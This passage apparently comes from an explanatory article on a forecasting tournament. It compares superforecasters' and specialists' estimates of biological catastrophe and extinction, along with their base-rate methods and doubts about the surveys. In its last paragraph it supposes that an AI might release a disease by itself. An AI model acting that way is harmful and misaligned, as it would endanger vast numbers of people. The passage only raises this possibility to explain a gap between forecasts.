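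Both groups' forecasts are open to doubt. Only seven of the specialists completed the final survey. The organisers had recruited some experts through groups concerned with existential risk, so the specialists were probably more worried than most people in their field. Nobody knows whether the superforecasters' skill at short-range questions carries over to events decades away, and nobody would survive human extinction to check their forecasts.

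Forecasters found it hard to choose a starting point because of the lack of past cases. For natural outbreaks that kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years, teams most often estimated a historical rate of 0.3 to 0.35 per cent a year, then adjusted it for modern medicine, travel and other changes. For biological weapons, forecasters disagreed about whether to count attempted and suspected attacks or only confirmed successes. Most counted only events that would have met the question's terms, which gave a rate of zero for nearly every question. Forecasters can't use a rate of zero to distinguish a chance of one in a hundred from one in a million.

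The teams disagreed about how hard it would be to create something deadly enough and whether anyone who had it could use it successfully. Many forecasters doubted that states or terrorists would want a weapon they couldn't aim. That doubt is much less reassuring about an omnicidal person, who wouldn't care who died.

Participants in the forecasting tournament did not debate the most extreme biological risks, so discussion could not narrow their disagreement. The organisers feared that written arguments about these risks might create information hazards, so they kept the questions out of the main tournament. Participants instead gave their estimates in private surveys before and after it, without explaining them. They did debate other threats, including AI, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that four months of argument, with incentives to share their best reasons, hardly changed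 either side's views.

The two groups gave fairly similar estimates on narrower questions about laboratory leaks and attacks with biological weapons, even though their estimates for extinction were far apart. Williams and the Institute suggest that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular causes. Another possibility is that the specialists were also thinking of causes the narrower questions left out, such as an AI releasing a disease by itself. If so, part of the gap is a disagreement about AI and has little to do with what a person could do.
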